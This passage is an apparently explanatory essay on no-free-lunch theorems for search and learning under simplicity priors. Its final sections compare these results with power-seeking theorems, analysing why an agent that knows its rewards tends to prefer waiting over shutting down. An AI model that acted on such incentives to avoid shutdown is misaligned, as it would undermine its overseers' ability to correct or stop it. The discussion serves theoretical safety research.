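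With this advantage, the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to |X| for every method, including those that no computer could run. This happens because the prior gives each needle function at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have under a uniform choice, and finding a uniformly placed needle takes (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average.

The Elias gamma code shows how strong this effect is. Suppose there are 1,048,575 points, and the code determines the probability that the needle is at each label. Trying the labels in ascending order then takes only 14.5 tries on average. If a coin flip decides whether to use this code or a uniform choice, the average rises to about 262,000, half of what any method needs under the uniform choice alone. Trying the labels in reverse order takes about 786,000. The order of search still matters, but the uniform cases make the average large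 even in ascending order. That order still finds the needle within 1,023 tries about half the time.

Everitt and his co-authors also prove a bound for other performance measures, as long as an algorithm can decide which of two results is worse. Given the code of a search method, a program can simulate the method on every function and output one on which it performs worst. This program's length doesn't grow with X, so the function it outputs has at least a fixed positive probability, however large X is. The method's expected loss is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the worst possible loss.

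This resembles Turner's program that searches for a permutation, but Ofer's objection doesn't apply because the prior supplies X and Y. The fraction can be very small, around 2^−100 for a method that takes 100 bits to describe, and the paper treats a bound with such a constant as mainly of theoretical interest.

### Turning an easy function into a hard one

Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001). For every function that a method optimises efficiently, one can construct many related functions on which the same method does badly.

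In Jansen's construction, the points are strings of n bits, and the original function f takes values from 0 to N − 1. Suppose the method makes 2^(n/3) tries on f. The first 2n/3 bits of each point divide the points into 2^(2n/3) blocks. The method can visit at most 2^(n/3) of them, so it visits at least one block with probability at most 2^(−n/3). The new function gives one point in that block a new highest value, N, and the block's other values can be changed as desired. The method behaves the same on the new function as on f until it enters the block, so it misses the maximum in those tries with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n/3).

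With n = 30, there are about a billion points, divided into about a million blocks of 1,024. A method that makes 1,024 tries misses the new maximum at least 99.9% of the time.

At least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) functions defeat the method in this way. Exponentially many of them are only slightly more complex than f, and the extra complexity grows in proportion to n. The simplest change sets f's value at one point to N and keeps all its other values. A program for the new function consists of the program for f, a fixed instruction and n bits to specify the point.

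This closely parallels the transfer bound. A change with a short description turns a function the method performs well on into one it performs badly on, so a simplicity prior must assign the bad functions some weight. With n = 30, each new function has at least 2^−(30+c) times the weight of f, where c is the length of the instruction.

In 1,024 tries, fewer than one point in 1,024 can have more than a 1/1,024 chance of being tried. The method would therefore almost always miss a new maximum at nearly any of the billion points. Adding such a maximum to f gives about 2^30 different functions, which together have about 2^−c times the weight of f, however long the strings are. As with Turner's permutations, the number of functions cancels the 30 bits needed to pick one.

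Unlike the transfer bound, this construction adds a value that f didn't have instead of permuting f, so the new function is in another orbit. The construction also depends on the method, and a method that happens to start at the new maximum would find it at once.

### Where simplicity is enough

Similar theorems exist for supervised learning, where a learner uses labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Simplicity helps much more here. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show that a simplicity prior gives a free lunch, and present a classification algorithm that performs well on all problems with compressible structure. The algorithm is computable only in the limit, so a computer can approach its answers, but there may be no way to tell when it has reached them.

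Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that this also roughly holds in practice. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are highly complex, but real problems tend to produce data of low complexity, and neural networks are also biased towards low complexity. The no-free-lunch theorem may therefore restrict practical machine learning very little.

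A needle function, which is 0 everywhere except at one point, shows why prediction is easier than optimisation. Predicting 0 everywhere is wrong only at that point, but a searcher has to find it. Power-seeking can pose a similar problem, because a prior that treats nearly all of a million end states alike may still single out the one where the agent shuts down.

### Where the comparison with power-seeking holds and fails

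Both kinds of theorem pair up functions within an orbit. Jansen's proof for closed sets runs method A on f, records the values it finds, and feeds them in the same order to method B. This defines a permuted version of f on which B finds exactly what A found on f. Constructing it from f requires only the programs for A and B. Different functions f give different results, so, with c again a constant of the machine,

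P(B succeeds) ≥ 2^−(K(A)+K(B)+c) · P(A succeeds)

for any definition of success based on the values found. This has the same form as the transfer bound, but A and B can trade places, so neither method has a built-in advantage.

In the power-seeking theorems, the environment gives one action an advantage. A search method can try any point, while an agent that shuts down can reach only candy and one that waits can reach chocolate or hug. The agent also knows its rewards when it chooses, whereas a search method has to discover the values. If the agent had to commit to an end state before learning the rewards 3, 2 and 1, each end state would be worth 2 on average over the six arrangements, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. Because the agent knows the rewards before it chooses, waiting is worth 2.67 on average, while shutting down is still worth only 2.

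This advantage disappears if a permutation can swap the options that follow the two actions. This happens, for example, with Turner's utility functions over complete records of actions and observations, where every orbit splits evenly between the actions.

Unequal weights also affect the two results differently. In optimisation, any difference in weight within an orbit breaks the equality on some measure, whereas a majority can persist despite some difference. If the four rows that favour waiting take 12 bits each, the two that favour shutdown have to take 11 bits each to match their total weight.

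Streeter's proof that a simplicity prior can't be constant on certain orbits therefore rules out equality between search methods, but it doesn't show that such a prior overturns a power-seeking majority. Whether it does depends on which goals are simpler and by how many bits.
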